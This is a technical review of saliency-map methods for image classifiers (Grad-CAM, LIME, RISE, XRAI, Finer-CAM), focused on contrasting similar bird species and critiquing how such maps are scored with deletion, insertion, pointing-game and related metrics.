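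Atemkeng, Chuma and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark Analysis of Saliency-Based Explainable Deep Learning Methods*, applied ten methods to a network that sorted radio galaxies into two types, one brightest near the centre and the other at its outer edges. They judged the maps from Grad-CAM and two related methods to be clearer than those from XRAI, which often highlighted noise. Fast XRAI, a variant, gave maps similar to the full version's but slightly noisier. They assessed only a handful of maps, by eye, for whether they matched what astronomers look for, so the result concerns localisation more than faithfulness. Radio galaxies are also blurry patches on a dark, noisy background, with few of the sharp edges that XRAI's segments follow. XRAI should work better on a crisp wing bar, though a soft change of shade between two similar birds might cause the same problem.

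## Why this species rather than a similar one

Two similar species share most of their features, so most of the evidence for one is also evidence for the other. A map that explains species A alone shows this shared evidence too, whatever its resolution. A distinguishing wing mark may therefore not stand out, even if XRAI puts it in its own segment or a larger input gives it a separate Grad-CAM cell.

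### Evidence that two species share

Consider a network that ends in average pooling and a linear layer, as ResNet-50 does, and suppose that only two of its feature maps, or channels, matter. One responds to the bird's body and the other to the wing mark, both equally strongly. The weights are invented:

| Channel | Weight for A | Weight for B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
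| Wing mark | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.8 |

Grad-CAM's map for A follows the first column of weights, so it shows the body four times as strongly as the mark. A map of the difference between A's and B's scores follows the last column and shows the mark eight times as strongly as the body. Both maps are faithful to the classifier, because the body accounts for most of A's score and the mark accounts for most of A's lead over B.

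Real classifiers have pairs of classes like this. Zhang and colleagues, who developed Finer-CAM, compared the weights that linear classifiers give to different classes and found that each class's weights were similar to those of only a few other classes. In the earlier example, Grad-CAM gave nearly the same map for the Grandala as for the Blue Grosbeak.

A class score can also contain evidence shared by every class. If we subtract 1.5 from the body weight of every class in the example, all the scores fall by the same amount, so no probability changes. But A's body weight is now 0.5, so its map shows the body and the mark equally, while the difference map stays the same. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, show that two networks can behave identically around an image and still have very different score-based maps. *Beyond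 Softmax* (2025) makes the same point about CAM.

This is probably less of a problem in practice than in principle. Lerma and Lucas show that the training errors for the class scores add up to zero across classes. Plain gradient descent therefore leaves each channel's average weight in the final layer where it started, usually near zero. Evidence shared by just two species doesn't average out this way, and it is the main difficulty on fine-grained data.

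### The contrast inside a probability

A class probability already involves a comparison with the other classes. Lerma and Lucas differentiate it with respect to $x$, which can be any pixel or feature value:

$$\frac{\partial P_A}{\partial x} = P_A\left(\frac{\partial S_A}{\partial x} - \sum_k P_k \frac{\partial S_k}{\partial x}\right)$$

If only A and B have a noticeable probability, then $P_A + P_B = 1$ and the formula reduces to

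$$\frac{\partial P_A}{\partial x} = P_A P_B\, \frac{\partial (S_A - S_B)}{\partial x}$$

The gradient of A's probability is therefore the gradient of the score difference, multiplied by a number that is the same for every pixel and channel. In the wing-mark example that number is about 0.73 × 0.27, or 0.20. It shrinks every value by the same factor, so the mark in the two-channel case would still be eight times as strong as the body.

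Wang and Wang, in *Why Not Other Classes?*, extend this to any number of classes. The gradient of A's probability is proportional to

$$\frac{\partial S_A}{\partial x} - \sum_{s \neq A} \frac{P_s}{1 - P_A}\, \frac{\partial S_s}{\partial x}$$

The contrast weights each rival by its share of the probability not assigned to A. In LIME's half-hidden photograph, the duck accounted for 96% of the contrast and B for only 4%, which helps to explain why the breast ranked above the mark.

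As published, the four methods differ in the contrast they contain:

| Method | Output it normally explains | Classes it contrasts with A |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Class score | None |
| LIME | Class probability | Likely rivals in photographs with superpixels hidden |
| RISE | Class probability | Likely rivals in photographs with about half the image hidden |
| XRAI | Class probability | Likely rivals along the paths from black and white images |

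Software may apply a method to a different output from the one used in the method's paper. Wang and Wang point out that classifiers in PyTorch, a popular programming library, usually leave out the softmax step, so tools often apply integrated gradients to the score instead of the probability. Lerma and Lucas found the reverse in Grad-CAM code that uses the probability. A study of similar species should therefore report which output it used as well as which method.

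Wang and Wang show how much the choice of output can matter, using a photograph of a black-footed albatross that a classifier mistook for a northern fulmar, with probabilities of 22.1% for the albatross and 73.1% for the fulmar. They blurred the regions that counted against the albatross according to its Grad-CAM map. This should have raised the albatross's probability, but it fell below 5%. When they computed the map from the probability instead, blurring the regions that counted against the albatross raised its probability to 83.5%.

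Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the test on many CUB photographs with a VGG-16. For each image, they took the two most probable species and measured the top one's share of their combined probability. They then kept only the regions that a Grad-CAM map marked as positive, or only the negative ones, and blurred the rest. They left out Grad-CAM's usual ReLU so the maps could include negative values.

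| Photographs | Map explains | Share before blurring | Positive regions kept | Negative regions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second species above 10% | Score | 0.712 | 0.747 | 0.428 |
| Second species above 10% | Probability | 0.712 | 0.858 | 0.271 |
| Second species below 10% | Score | 0.985 | 0.981 | 0.442 |
| Second species below 10% | Probability | 0.985 | 0.979 | 0.351 |

When the classifier gave two species similar probabilities, the probability maps separated the evidence much better. Eriksson and colleagues concede that this is unsurprising, because the test measures probability and these maps explain it. The result is still useful, because a map could follow the gradient correctly but still fail when large parts of the photograph are blurred.

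They also tried subtracting the average of all the other classes. The maps hardly differed from ordinary Grad-CAM maps, as we would expect if most of the other 199 species share little with A. A method has to give a close relative of A a large weight to remove the evidence that the two species share.

### Where the contrast fades

The benefit is much smaller when one species dominates, as the last two rows of the table show. Eriksson and colleagues explain that the second species then often has a probability below 0.1%, much closer to the third species' probability than to the first's. The remaining probability is spread over many species whose evidence largely cancels out, so the map goes back to showing A's score. They saw a similar effect in photographs of food, where one dish dominated and several others had about 5% each.

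High confidence alone doesn't cause this. If A has 99.9% and B has nearly all of the remaining 0.1%, the formula still contrasts A almost entirely with B. The multiplier becomes tiny, but Grad-CAM rescales its map, so the multiplier's size matters only if the numbers become too small for the computer to represent accurately. Lerma and Lucas nevertheless recommend the score for Grad-CAM, because of vanishing gradients, and the probability for integrated gradients. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) recommends the reverse.

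Explaining the score difference directly avoids this choice, because its gradient has no multiplier and the user names the rival.

Methods that hide parts of the image have a more serious problem with confident predictions. In the wing-mark example, hiding the mark cut the probability of A from 73% to 38%. If A's score had been 8 above B's instead of 1, the drop would have been only about 0.1 percentage points, far too small for RISE to detect with 8,000 masks. LIME, RISE and XRAI partly avoid this because they also use images in which the classifier is less certain, but the main alternative to A in those images may not be B.

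### Finer-CAM

Finer-CAM brings the contrast into Grad-CAM by changing the output it explains. It replaces A's score with the difference between A's score and a multiple of a similar class's score. If $\alpha_k^A$ is Grad-CAM's weight for channel $k$ and class A, the new weight is

$$\alpha_k^{A,B} = \alpha_k^A - \gamma\, \alpha_k^B$$

The strength $\gamma$ is 0 for ordinary Grad-CAM and 1 for the full score difference. Zhang and colleagues repeat this for the three classes most similar to A and average the results:

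$$L^A_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\frac{1}{3}\sum_{B}\sum_k \alpha_k^{A,B} F^k_{ij}\right)$$

In the main comparison, the rival species are the classes with the second, third and fourth highest predictions for the image. The method uses the network's weights for each rival species and doesn't need a photograph of it.

The subtraction has to come before the ReLU. Suppose a patch of plumage lowers species A's score by 0.5 and species B's by 2. The patch favours A over B by 1.5, but a ReLU would set it to zero in each species' own map, so subtracting the two maps would also give zero there. Zhang and colleagues show that subtracting finished maps also gives noisier pictures.

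Their default strength is 0.6. In the two-channel example, that isn't enough to put the mark first:

| Strength $\gamma$ | Body | Wing mark |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Grad-CAM) | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 (default) | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

The mark ranks above the body once the strength passes about 0.68. Averaging over three rival species can weaken the contrast further, because the two besides B may not share A's body colour. To see only how A differs from B, it is therefore better to compare just those two, with the strength set near 1.

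*CASE* sets the strength automatically. It uses a record of the classifier's mistakes to choose the classes that the classifier most often confuses with A, averages their gradients, and removes the part of A's gradient that points in the same direction as that average. With the two-channel weights and B as the only rival, this is equivalent to a strength of 0.99 and makes the mark about six times as strong as the body.

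Comparisons with different rival species can bring out different details. For one yellow bird, the Grad-CAM map highlighted the neck and chest, which are also yellow in its three closest relatives. When the bird was compared with each relative separately, Finer-CAM highlighted the wing, the head and the back. Swapping A and B in the formula shows which features in the photograph point to the rival, which could help explain a near miss.

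Zhang and colleagues also report that Finer-CAM removes background that the two species share, such as a beach. This makes the map cleaner but can hide a flaw in the classifier. If the classifier recognises both a gull and a tern partly by the sea, the sea will mostly disappear from the map. Ordinary Grad-CAM is better for finding such a shortcut.

### What Finer-CAM improves

The tests cover CUB, Birds-525, Cars, FishVista (a collection of fish photographs) and, in the supplement, FGVC-Aircraft at the family level. Zhang and colleagues trained linear classifiers on top of two existing networks: CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, and DINOv2, which learned from images without labels.

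Their main measure is the relative drop. They hide the brightest 5% or 10% of pixels and subtract the fall in the most similar class's probability from the fall in A's. The result shows how much A's lead has shrunk. Here are some of the results for Grad-CAM without and with Finer-CAM:

| Dataset and network | Relative drop, 5% hidden (higher is better) | Deletion score (lower is better) | Localisation (higher is better) |
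|---|---|---|---|
| Birds-525, CLIP | 0.174 → 0.192 | 0.079 → 0.076 | Not reported |
| CUB, CLIP | 0.101 → 0.112 | 0.024 → 0.024 | 0.582 → 0.629 |
| Cars, CLIP | 0.055 → 0.060 | 0.024 → 0.024 | 0.561 → 0.565 |
| Aircraft, DINOv2 | 0.242 → 0.270 | 0.178 → 0.178 | 0.561 → 0.586 |
| FishVista, DINOv2 | 0.206 → 0.224 | 0.132 → 0.135 | Not reported |

Zhang and colleagues also added their contrast to two related methods, Layer-CAM and Score-CAM, and the relative drop improved in 59 of the 60 comparisons across the main paper and the supplement. The exception was Score-CAM on Birds-525 with DINOv2, where it fell from 0.042 to 0.036 with 5% of the pixels hidden. The gains are small, though. On CUB, hiding the pixels chosen by Finer-CAM cut the species' lead by about one percentage point more than hiding those chosen by Grad-CAM.

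The measure also favours methods that subtract a competing class's score. On Birds-525, comparing A with only the second prediction gave a relative drop of 0.198, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this directly optimises the measure. Comparing A with only the fourth prediction gave 0.174, no better than Grad-CAM.

Deletion scores barely change, and some get slightly worse. On Birds-525, the main paper reports 0.076 against 0.079 for Grad-CAM, but even this small improvement is uncertain because the supplement lists 0.080 for what appears to be the same setting. Zhang and colleagues argue that deletion overlooks similar classes and that comparing whole curves is meaningless when the important details are small. The second argument is stronger, because the curve covers the removal of the entire image and a small mark affects only its start. The first overlooks that the curve tracks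 a probability, which does depend on the similar classes.

The localisation score is the share of the map that falls inside a box around the whole object, so it can't show whether more of the map falls on the mark. Hiding 5% of the pixels is also a coarse test for small details, because the hidden area is about ten times the size of the wing mark. These results are decent evidence that Finer-CAM shifts the map towards features that separate the classes, but weaker evidence that it can isolate a small mark. Finer-CAM's grid is also no finer than Grad-CAM's.

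Finer-CAM also often fails when the classifier predicts the wrong class. The failed examples in the supplement, where even Grad-CAM highlights large areas outside the object, are mostly images the classifier got wrong. The CLIP-based classifier identified only 58.4% of CUB birds correctly, so this could affect many images.

### Earlier contrastive maps

Methods for contrasting two classes existed before 2025. A tutorial by AlRegib and Prabhushankar (2023) describes Contrast-CAM, a 2020 version of Grad-CAM that backpropagates a loss between the predicted class and a chosen rival. If that loss is the usual cross-entropy and only A and B are plausible, its gradient is again proportional to the gradient of the score difference.

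Wang and Vasconcelos (2020), in *SCOUT*, multiply maps instead of subtracting them. Their map is the product of three others:

$$d_{ij} = a_{ij}(A)\,\big(\max a(B) - a_{ij}(B)\big)\, a_{ij}(\text{confidence})$$

The first factor is high where the image supports A, and the second is high where it gives little support to B. Wang and Vasconcelos argue that these two factors alone are too imprecise for similar classes because both maps cover much of the object. The third factor therefore highlights regions that make the classifier confident. The simplest confidence measure is the highest class probability, but a separate network that predicts how easy an image is to classify gave the best results.

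Wang and Vasconcelos tested the maps on CUB by checking whether the highlighted region contained a body part whose attributes differ between the two species. SCOUT did better than ordinary maps of A alone, especially when the rival was a similar species. With VGG-16, the region was one cell of a 14 by 14 grid, the same size as the wing mark. For similar rivals, SCOUT's precision was 0.64, compared with 0.56 for an earlier method by Goyal, Wu and colleagues. The standard was fairly lenient, because they counted the most dissimilar 80% of part and species-pair combinations as correct answers.

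*Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) introduced that earlier method, which looks for a change that would turn A into B. It takes a photograph that the classifier labels B and tries copying each cell of its feature maps into each cell of the A photograph's feature maps. It keeps the replacement that most increases the probability of B, then repeats the process until the classifier chooses B. With a 7 by 7 grid, the first search covers 2,401 pairs of cells.

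On CUB, changing the classifier's prediction to a similar species took 5.3 swaps on average, compared with 7.4 for a random species. The best first cell to swap in the photograph of species A stayed the same 78% of the time when Goyal and colleagues used a different photograph of species B, but only 42% of the time when they replaced B with another species. So the explanation depends, as it should, more on the rival species than on the photograph chosen to represent it.

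Unlike a saliency map, a swap also shows what the rival species has instead. But the two swapped cells lay near the same body part only 20% of the time, and one example replaced a bird's head with another bird's legs. *Making Heads or Tails* (2022) requires both regions to show the same part and uses several photographs of the rival. It reports 27% better consistency between parts than a competing method on three fine-grained datasets, at about ten times the speed. SCOUT is also faster because it avoids the search. With VGG-16, it processed 26.5 images per second, compared with 0.02 for Goyal and colleagues' method.

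### Adding the contrast to LIME, RISE and XRAI

LIME and RISE can use any output, so the simplest change is to give them $S_A - S_B$ in place of $P_A$. This works even if a classifier reveals only probabilities, because the softmax formula gives

$$\log P_A - \log P_B = S_A - S_B$$

The change needs no extra runs, since the classifier returns every class's output for each altered photograph. In the half-hidden photograph from the LIME example, it puts the mark first:

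| Output explained | Effect of hiding the breast | Effect of hiding the mark |
|---|---|---|
| $P_A$ | −0.10 | −0.08 |
| $P_A - P_B$ | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| $P_A / (P_A + P_B)$ | 0 | −0.35 |
| $S_A - S_B$ | 0 | −1.5 |

Subtracting the probabilities reduces the breast's effect but doesn't remove it, because the duck still influences both of them. The last two outputs remove it completely here, but only because the breast supports both species by exactly the same amount, which a real breast patch rarely does. When so much of a photograph is hidden that A and B both have tiny probabilities, their score difference may also be mostly noise. The ratio in the third row limits the effect of that noise because it always lies between 0 and 1.

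*Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification*, by Xie, Li and colleagues, proposes a contrastive method that can use Grad-CAM, RISE or LIME. It first groups classes that often appear together among a classifier's top predictions, such as cello and violin. One map then shows what supports the group over other groups, and a second shows what supports one class over the rest of its group. When a ResNet-50 labelled a photograph as a cello, the second map highlighted the broad bottom of the instrument. Grouping would help with the duck because the wing mark would only have to separate A from B.

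Xie and colleagues subtract finished maps, but Zhang and colleagues found that this gives noisy results with Grad-CAM. This is less of a concern with RISE. It has no ReLU, so if both maps use the same masks and the software hasn't rescaled them, their difference is exactly the RISE map of $P_A - P_B$. The same holds for LIME with ridge regression but not for the original version, which may select different superpixels for each class. *Counterfactual-based Saliency Map* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) instead introduces a perturbation method designed specifically for contrastive questions.

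For XRAI, the change is made in the integrated gradients step. In the earlier calculation from a black baseline, integrated gradients of $S_A - S_B$ would attribute 0 to the breast and 1.5 to the mark, instead of 0.08 and 0.35. XRAI could then rank its segments as usual. The breast would no longer compete with the mark in the ranking, although the mark would still need its own segment.

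## How saliency maps are scored, and results on everyday images

Researchers have no correct saliency map to compare a map with, because the classifier's reasons are what the map is supposed to reveal. They therefore use indirect scores to judge whether a map is right. The papers that introduced RISE and XRAI each proposed such scores. Their results, and those of most later comparisons, come from everyday photographs of things like goldfish and sports cars, where classes seldom differ by only one small mark.

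### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed the deletion and insertion scores in 2018, in the paper that introduced RISE. For the deletion score, software ranks the pixels by their value in the map, then blacks them out a few at a time from the highest down, running the classifier after each step until the whole photograph is black. The score is the area under the curve of class probability against the share of pixels removed. If the map gives the highest values to the pixels the classifier relies on, the probability drops early and the area is small. The insertion score starts from a heavily blurred copy and restores the original pixels in the same order, so a good map gives an early rise and a large area.

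Insertion and deletion use different fills. When sharp pixels are inserted on a plain canvas, they create an outline that the classifier might mistake for an object, such as an oval region for a balloon. A blurred canvas avoids these hard edges, and it gave higher insertion scores for every method. Blur works badly for deletion because a good classifier can often guess the content of a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

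Petsiuk and colleagues explained the most probable class for photographs in ImageNet's validation set. Their results include a sliding window, a simpler method that covers one 64 by 64 pixel square at a time.

| Method | ResNet-50 deletion | ResNet-50 insertion | VGG-16 deletion | VGG-16 insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | 0.1421 | 0.6618 | 0.1158 | 0.5917 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.1232 | 0.6766 | 0.1087 | 0.6149 |
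| LIME | 0.1217 | 0.6940 | 0.1014 | 0.6167 |
| RISE | 0.1076 | 0.7267 | 0.0980 | 0.6663 |

RISE came first in every column. Its lead is clear in insertion, but in deletion on VGG-16 it beat LIME by only 0.0034, and its score had a standard deviation of 0.0025 across three sets of masks. On ResNet-50, RISE also used 8,000 masked images and LIME only 1,000, so some of the gap may come from the extra computation. Grad-CAM, which used a single backward pass, scored within 0.002 of LIME in deletion on ResNet-50.

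Petsiuk and colleagues write that the scores are better for ResNet-50, as expected of the better classifier. This holds for insertion, but every method's deletion score is worse on ResNet-50. A more confident classifier may start from a higher probability and need more of the image removed before that probability falls, which would raise both curves. The scores can therefore be used to compare two maps of the same classifier, but a difference between two classifiers may have little to do with the maps.

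### What the deletion score registers of a small mark

Suppose a classifier gives species A a probability of 0.9, which drops to 0.1 once the whole wing mark has gone and then stays there. If a share $a$ of the image has disappeared by that point, the deletion score is

$$0.9a + 0.1(1-a) = 0.1 + 0.8a$$

The table assumes that the mark is the last part of each region to go:

| Region removed first | Share of the image | Deletion score |
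|---|---|---|
| Exactly the mark, 16 by 16 pixels | 0.5% | 0.104 |
| One cell of a 7 by 7 grid, 32 by 32 pixels | 2.0% | 0.116 |
| A patch of 64 by 64 pixels | 8.2% | 0.165 |
| The whole bird, a third of the frame | 33.3% | 0.367 |

An exact map scores only 0.012 better than a map four times too large. That is less than the 0.016 gap between RISE and Grad-CAM on ResNet-50, so other differences between methods could easily hide it. The step size also matters. If the software removes 1% of the pixels (about 500) at a time, the exact map scores the same as any other map that places the mark among the first 500 pixels removed.

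A smooth map can score nearly as well on deletion as an exact one, because deletion depends only on the order of the pixels. If a broad bump peaks in the middle of the mark, the mark disappears within the first 500 pixels or so, and the score is about 0.107 however far the bump spreads over the wing. The heat map would show a large highlighted area, but its size barely affects the score.

Insertion is even less sensitive here. Suppose the blurred bird gets a probability of 0.5 for A, and restoring the mark raises it to 0.9. The exact map then scores 0.898 on insertion, and the full cell scores 0.892. With stronger blur, the classifier may no longer recognise a bird, so restoring the mark alone would not raise the probability, and a map of the whole bird could score higher than a map of the mark. On similar species, the strength of the blur may therefore determine which of these maps gets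 the higher insertion score.

### The pointing game

The pointing game tests how well a saliency map locates an object. A map scores a hit if its highest point lies inside the box people drew around the object. The final score is the share of hits, averaged over the object categories. Petsiuk and colleagues used the game to test RISE on two sets of everyday scenes, PASCAL VOC and Microsoft COCO. RISE's strongest competitors were CAM and contrastive excitation backpropagation, which traces the evidence for a class back through the network and subtracts the evidence against it.

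| Method | VGG-16, VOC | VGG-16, COCO | ResNet-50, VOC | ResNet-50, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | 80.0% | 49.6% | 89.2% | 57.4% |
| CAM | Not applicable | Not applicable | 90.6% | 58.4% |
| RISE | 87.3% | 50.7% | 88.9% | 55.6% |

RISE led on VGG-16 but came third on ResNet-50. The comparison leaves out Grad-CAM but includes CAM, whose map has the same peak as Grad-CAM's in a network that ends in average pooling and one linear layer. Grad-CAM at the last layer of such a network would therefore have beaten RISE by about two points on VOC and three on COCO. LIME is also missing, and it doesn't suit the pointing game well because every pixel in its top superpixel has the same value, which leaves no single highest point.

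Only the peak counts, so a map can spread over half the photograph and still score a hit. In the wing-mark example, a peak anywhere on the bird would count as a hit. Kapishnikov and colleagues observed that Grad-CAM tends to highlight the space between objects when there are several, so a coarse map can still miss in those photographs.

### Information curves and the XRAI results

Kapishnikov and colleagues introduced performance information curves with XRAI in 2019. Like insertion, the test starts from a blurred photograph and sharpens the most important regions first. Instead of the number of restored pixels, the horizontal axis shows the file size of the partly sharp image as a fraction of the original's, with both compressed using WebP, a common image format.

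File size is a rough measure of how much information the image contains. A few pixels along the edges of a cat can make it recognisable, while the same number from the middle of its fur may reveal very little, so an area measure would treat unequal amounts of evidence as equal. Kapishnikov and colleagues also argue that an area axis heavily penalises methods that produce connected regions, because a grainy map can spread the same number of pixels across much of the picture.

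They plot two curves against this axis. The accuracy information curve shows how often the classifier is right at each information level. The softmax information curve shows the probability of the original label as a proportion of its value for the untouched photograph. A larger area under either curve is better.

| Method | ResNet-50 softmax | ResNet-50 accuracy | Inception softmax | Inception accuracy |
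|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.749 | 0.728 | 0.720 | 0.727 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.760 | 0.727 | 0.703 | 0.724 |
| Integrated gradients, black and white baselines | 0.575 | 0.579 | 0.601 | 0.634 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 0.515 | 0.527 | 0.530 | 0.576 |
| Edge detector | 0.473 | 0.552 | 0.403 | 0.514 |
| Pixels in random order | 0.445 | 0.473 | 0.278 | 0.401 |

According to the paper's abstract, XRAI produces better results than other saliency methods for common models and ImageNet. On Inception, XRAI led on both the softmax and accuracy curves. On ResNet-50, however, Grad-CAM had the higher softmax curve, and the two methods' accuracy curves differed by only 0.001, which is too little to show which is better. The edge detector ignores the classifier, but its accuracy curve on ResNet-50 was higher than that of integrated gradients with a black baseline, so a higher curve doesn't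 necessarily mean that a map explains the classifier better.

XRAI's lead was much larger on images with hand-drawn object outlines. Its area under the curve for separating object from background was 0.836, against 0.742 for Grad-CAM. Its F1 score, which combines how much of the object the map covers with how much of the map lies on the object, was 0.786 against 0.715, and its mean absolute error was 0.149 against 0.194. XRAI's segments follow visible edges, which gives it an advantage at matching outlines.

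Kapishnikov and colleagues suggest that their curves could replace a localisation test when no one has outlined the objects, because the methods ranked similarly on both. However, the large gap in one test shrank to almost nothing in the other. The substitution would be risky on fine-grained data anyway, since a map that fills a bird's outline mostly shows plumage that its relatives share.

### Scores that resemble the method

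Saliency methods often do best on scores proposed in the same paper. RISE led on deletion and insertion, XRAI on most of the information curves, and Finer-CAM on the relative drop. This can happen without any rigging, because people who design a method and a score together usually base both on the same idea of importance. It therefore helps to compare the method's procedure with the score's, step by step.

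RISE makes a map by setting parts of the photograph to zero and recording the class probability, and the deletion score uses the same two steps. A RISE map is therefore fairly close to a direct estimate of what deletion measures, while Grad-CAM explains the class score without removing anything. RISE also led on insertion, which counts in its favour because insertion uses a blurred background that RISE's masks never produce.

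XRAI resembles its scoring metric in a different way. It ranks connected segments, and a sharp connected region on a blurred background should take fewer bytes than the same number of scattered sharp pixels. XRAI and the version of integrated gradients with two baselines start from the same pixel values, but grouping them into segments raised the softmax-curve score on ResNet-50 from 0.575 to 0.749. Some of this gain probably comes from a less noisy ranking, and some may come from the file-size axis or the classifier's difficulty with grainy images. Grad-CAM, which also highlights connected regions, was the only other method to score close to XRAI.

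### A survey that ran all four methods

The RISE paper predates XRAI, and the XRAI paper's comparison leaves out LIME and RISE. Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2021) tested all four methods in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models*. They computed insertion and deletion scores on 100 images from each of three datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet. They used VGG-16 for ImageNet and a small convolutional network for the other two. The ImageNet results below show the standard deviation across images in brackets.

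| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.21 (0.19) | 0.139 (0.12) | 0.25 seconds |
| LIME | 0.34 (0.25) | 0.051 (0.05) | 50 seconds |
| RISE | 0.50 (0.26) | 0.044 (0.05) | 21 seconds |
| XRAI | 0.40 (0.26) | 0.086 (0.11) | 18 seconds |

RISE did best of the four on both scores. With 100 images and a standard deviation of 0.26, an average has a standard error of about 0.03, so RISE's 0.10 lead over XRAI in insertion is probably real. Its 0.007 lead over LIME in deletion could easily be chance. According to the survey's text, RISE was the best of all nine saliency methods in the benchmark in three out of five experiments, but the table has six columns and RISE is best or tied for best in four.

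XRAI and LIME rank in opposite orders on the two scores. LIME did especially badly on the digits, with a deletion score of 0.388 against 0.120 for RISE. On small images, the default segmentation sometimes returned the whole picture as one superpixel, so this result reflects the segmentation settings more than the fitting of a linear model. The running times are only order-of-magnitude figures, but they don't depend on the number of classifier runs alone, since LIME usually needs fewer runs than RISE and still took longer.

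Grad-CAM's insertion score was far behind LIME's in the survey, at 0.21 against 0.34, but Petsiuk and colleagues, who also used VGG-16 on ImageNet, found the two almost level, at 0.615 and 0.617. Differences in blur, step size or choice of images could explain why every score is lower in the survey, but they don't obviously explain why Grad-CAM's fell so much further. The implementation of Grad-CAM or the choice of layer may have contributed. Scores from different papers are therefore not interchangeable, even when the metric and the network have the same names.

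The maps can differ widely on the same photograph. For an ice hockey scene that ImageNet labels "puck", LIME highlighted the ice, XRAI the player's stick, RISE the player and Grad-CAM the fans. In another photograph, which the network classified as a seashore with a probability of 0.91, LIME, RISE and Grad-CAM all highlighted a promontory. Bodria and colleagues say these methods were fooled, because "promontory" is a different class, to which the network gave a probability of only 0.04. But a promontory may also be good evidence for a seashore, just as a breast colour can be evidence for two related birds.

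### Photographs unlike any in training

On ImageNet deletion, two methods beat all four of these by a wide margin. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass a prediction back through the network to individual pixels, both scored 0.014. Their insertion scores, though, were only 0.28. Integrated gradients shows the same split when compared with XRAI, which groups its values into regions:

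| Map | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.27 | 0.029 |
| XRAI | 0.40 | 0.086 |

A likely reason is that blacking out scattered pixels damages the texture of the whole photograph. A network trained on intact photographs may then fail no matter which pixels are blacked out, so a grainy map can get a good deletion score without identifying the pixels the network relies on. Petsiuk and colleagues gave RISE coarse masks partly to avoid this problem, but their deletion score still has it when the map being scored is grainy.

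Altered photographs like these are off-distribution, meaning they differ from everything the classifier saw in training. Blurring reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2020) shows an insertion sequence for an aeroplane in which the probability rose from close to zero to nearly one after a few more pixels appeared. A jump like that might mean that the added pixels were vital, or that the earlier image was too unlike the training images for the classifier to recognise.

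ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", deletes the pixels that a method ranks highest from every training and test image, then trains a new network on the altered training images. If the new network is much less accurate, the deleted pixels must have contained information about the class. The drop can't be due to the gaps being unfamiliar, because the new network was trained on images with gaps.

Retraining, however, tests what a new network can learn from the altered photographs, which may differ from what the original classifier used. Suppose species A has both an eye ring and a wing mark, and the original classifier used only the mark. If a perfect map highlights the mark and the software removes it from every photograph, the new network can learn the eye ring and stay just as accurate, so a correct explanation would look useless. The new network can also learn from the gaps themselves,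 for example by using the shape of the hole to tell the species apart if the software cuts a small square from the wing of every A and something else from every B.

The test also takes a lot of computation, because it needs a map for every image in the dataset. At the survey's 21 seconds per RISE map, the 11,788 CUB photographs would take about three days, and ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million training images would take most of a year. The test then requires training a new network for each level of removal.

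### Tests with a known answer

Another reply is to build images whose correct explanation is known. In *Assessing Fidelity in XAI post-hoc techniques*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2023) placed simple shapes on patterned backgrounds and calculated each image's label from the shapes. They trained a convolutional network to near-perfect accuracy, then compared the results of 13 explanation methods with each shape's correct importance. The methods included Grad-CAM, LIME and RISE, but not XRAI.

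Their main measure was the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to turn one map into the other if both are treated as piles of earth. A distance of zero means the maps match perfectly.

| Method | Background of regular lines | One wood texture | 5,640 different textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0.019 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.064 | 0.045 | 0.030 |
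| Grad-CAM | 0.225 | 0.313 | 0.256 |
| LIME | 0.460 | 0.387 | 0.394 |
| RISE | 0.913 | 0.823 | 0.302 |

The three region-based methods all did much worse than the others. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute LIME's and RISE's results to off-distribution images, and Grad-CAM's to the enlargement of a small grid. They suggest that a network trained on thousands of backgrounds learns to ignore them, which makes masked images less disruptive. RISE's improvement in the last column fits this idea well, but LIME's score didn't improve at all, so the explanation is incomplete.

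Part of RISE's poor result may come from how the measure handles its maps, which have values above zero even in irrelevant places. If the software doesn't subtract this background level before scoring, most of the map's total value lies outside the shapes, even when the peaks are in the right places.

The same thing may have happened in Li and colleagues' comparison of seven methods, which included Grad-CAM and RISE but not LIME or XRAI. They averaged the results over VOC and COCO, and over ResNet-50 and VGG-16:

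| Measure | Grad-CAM | RISE |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion, minus the blurred image's probability | 0.430 | 0.434 |
| Pointing game | 0.754 | 0.750 |
| Share of the salient region on the object | 0.577 | 0.217 |

The two methods tie on insertion and the pointing game but differ widely on compactness. Li and colleagues define compactness as the share of salient pixels that lie on the object, counting a pixel as salient if its value is above half the map's maximum. In the earlier RISE example, the breast had a value of 0.35 and the sky 0.30, so both would count as salient. If every pixel passes the threshold, the score is just the share of the photograph that the object fills. Li and colleagues attribute RISE's low score to off-distribution masks, which may also contribute. Subtracting each map's lowest value before applying the threshold would help separate the effect of the masks from that of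 high background values.

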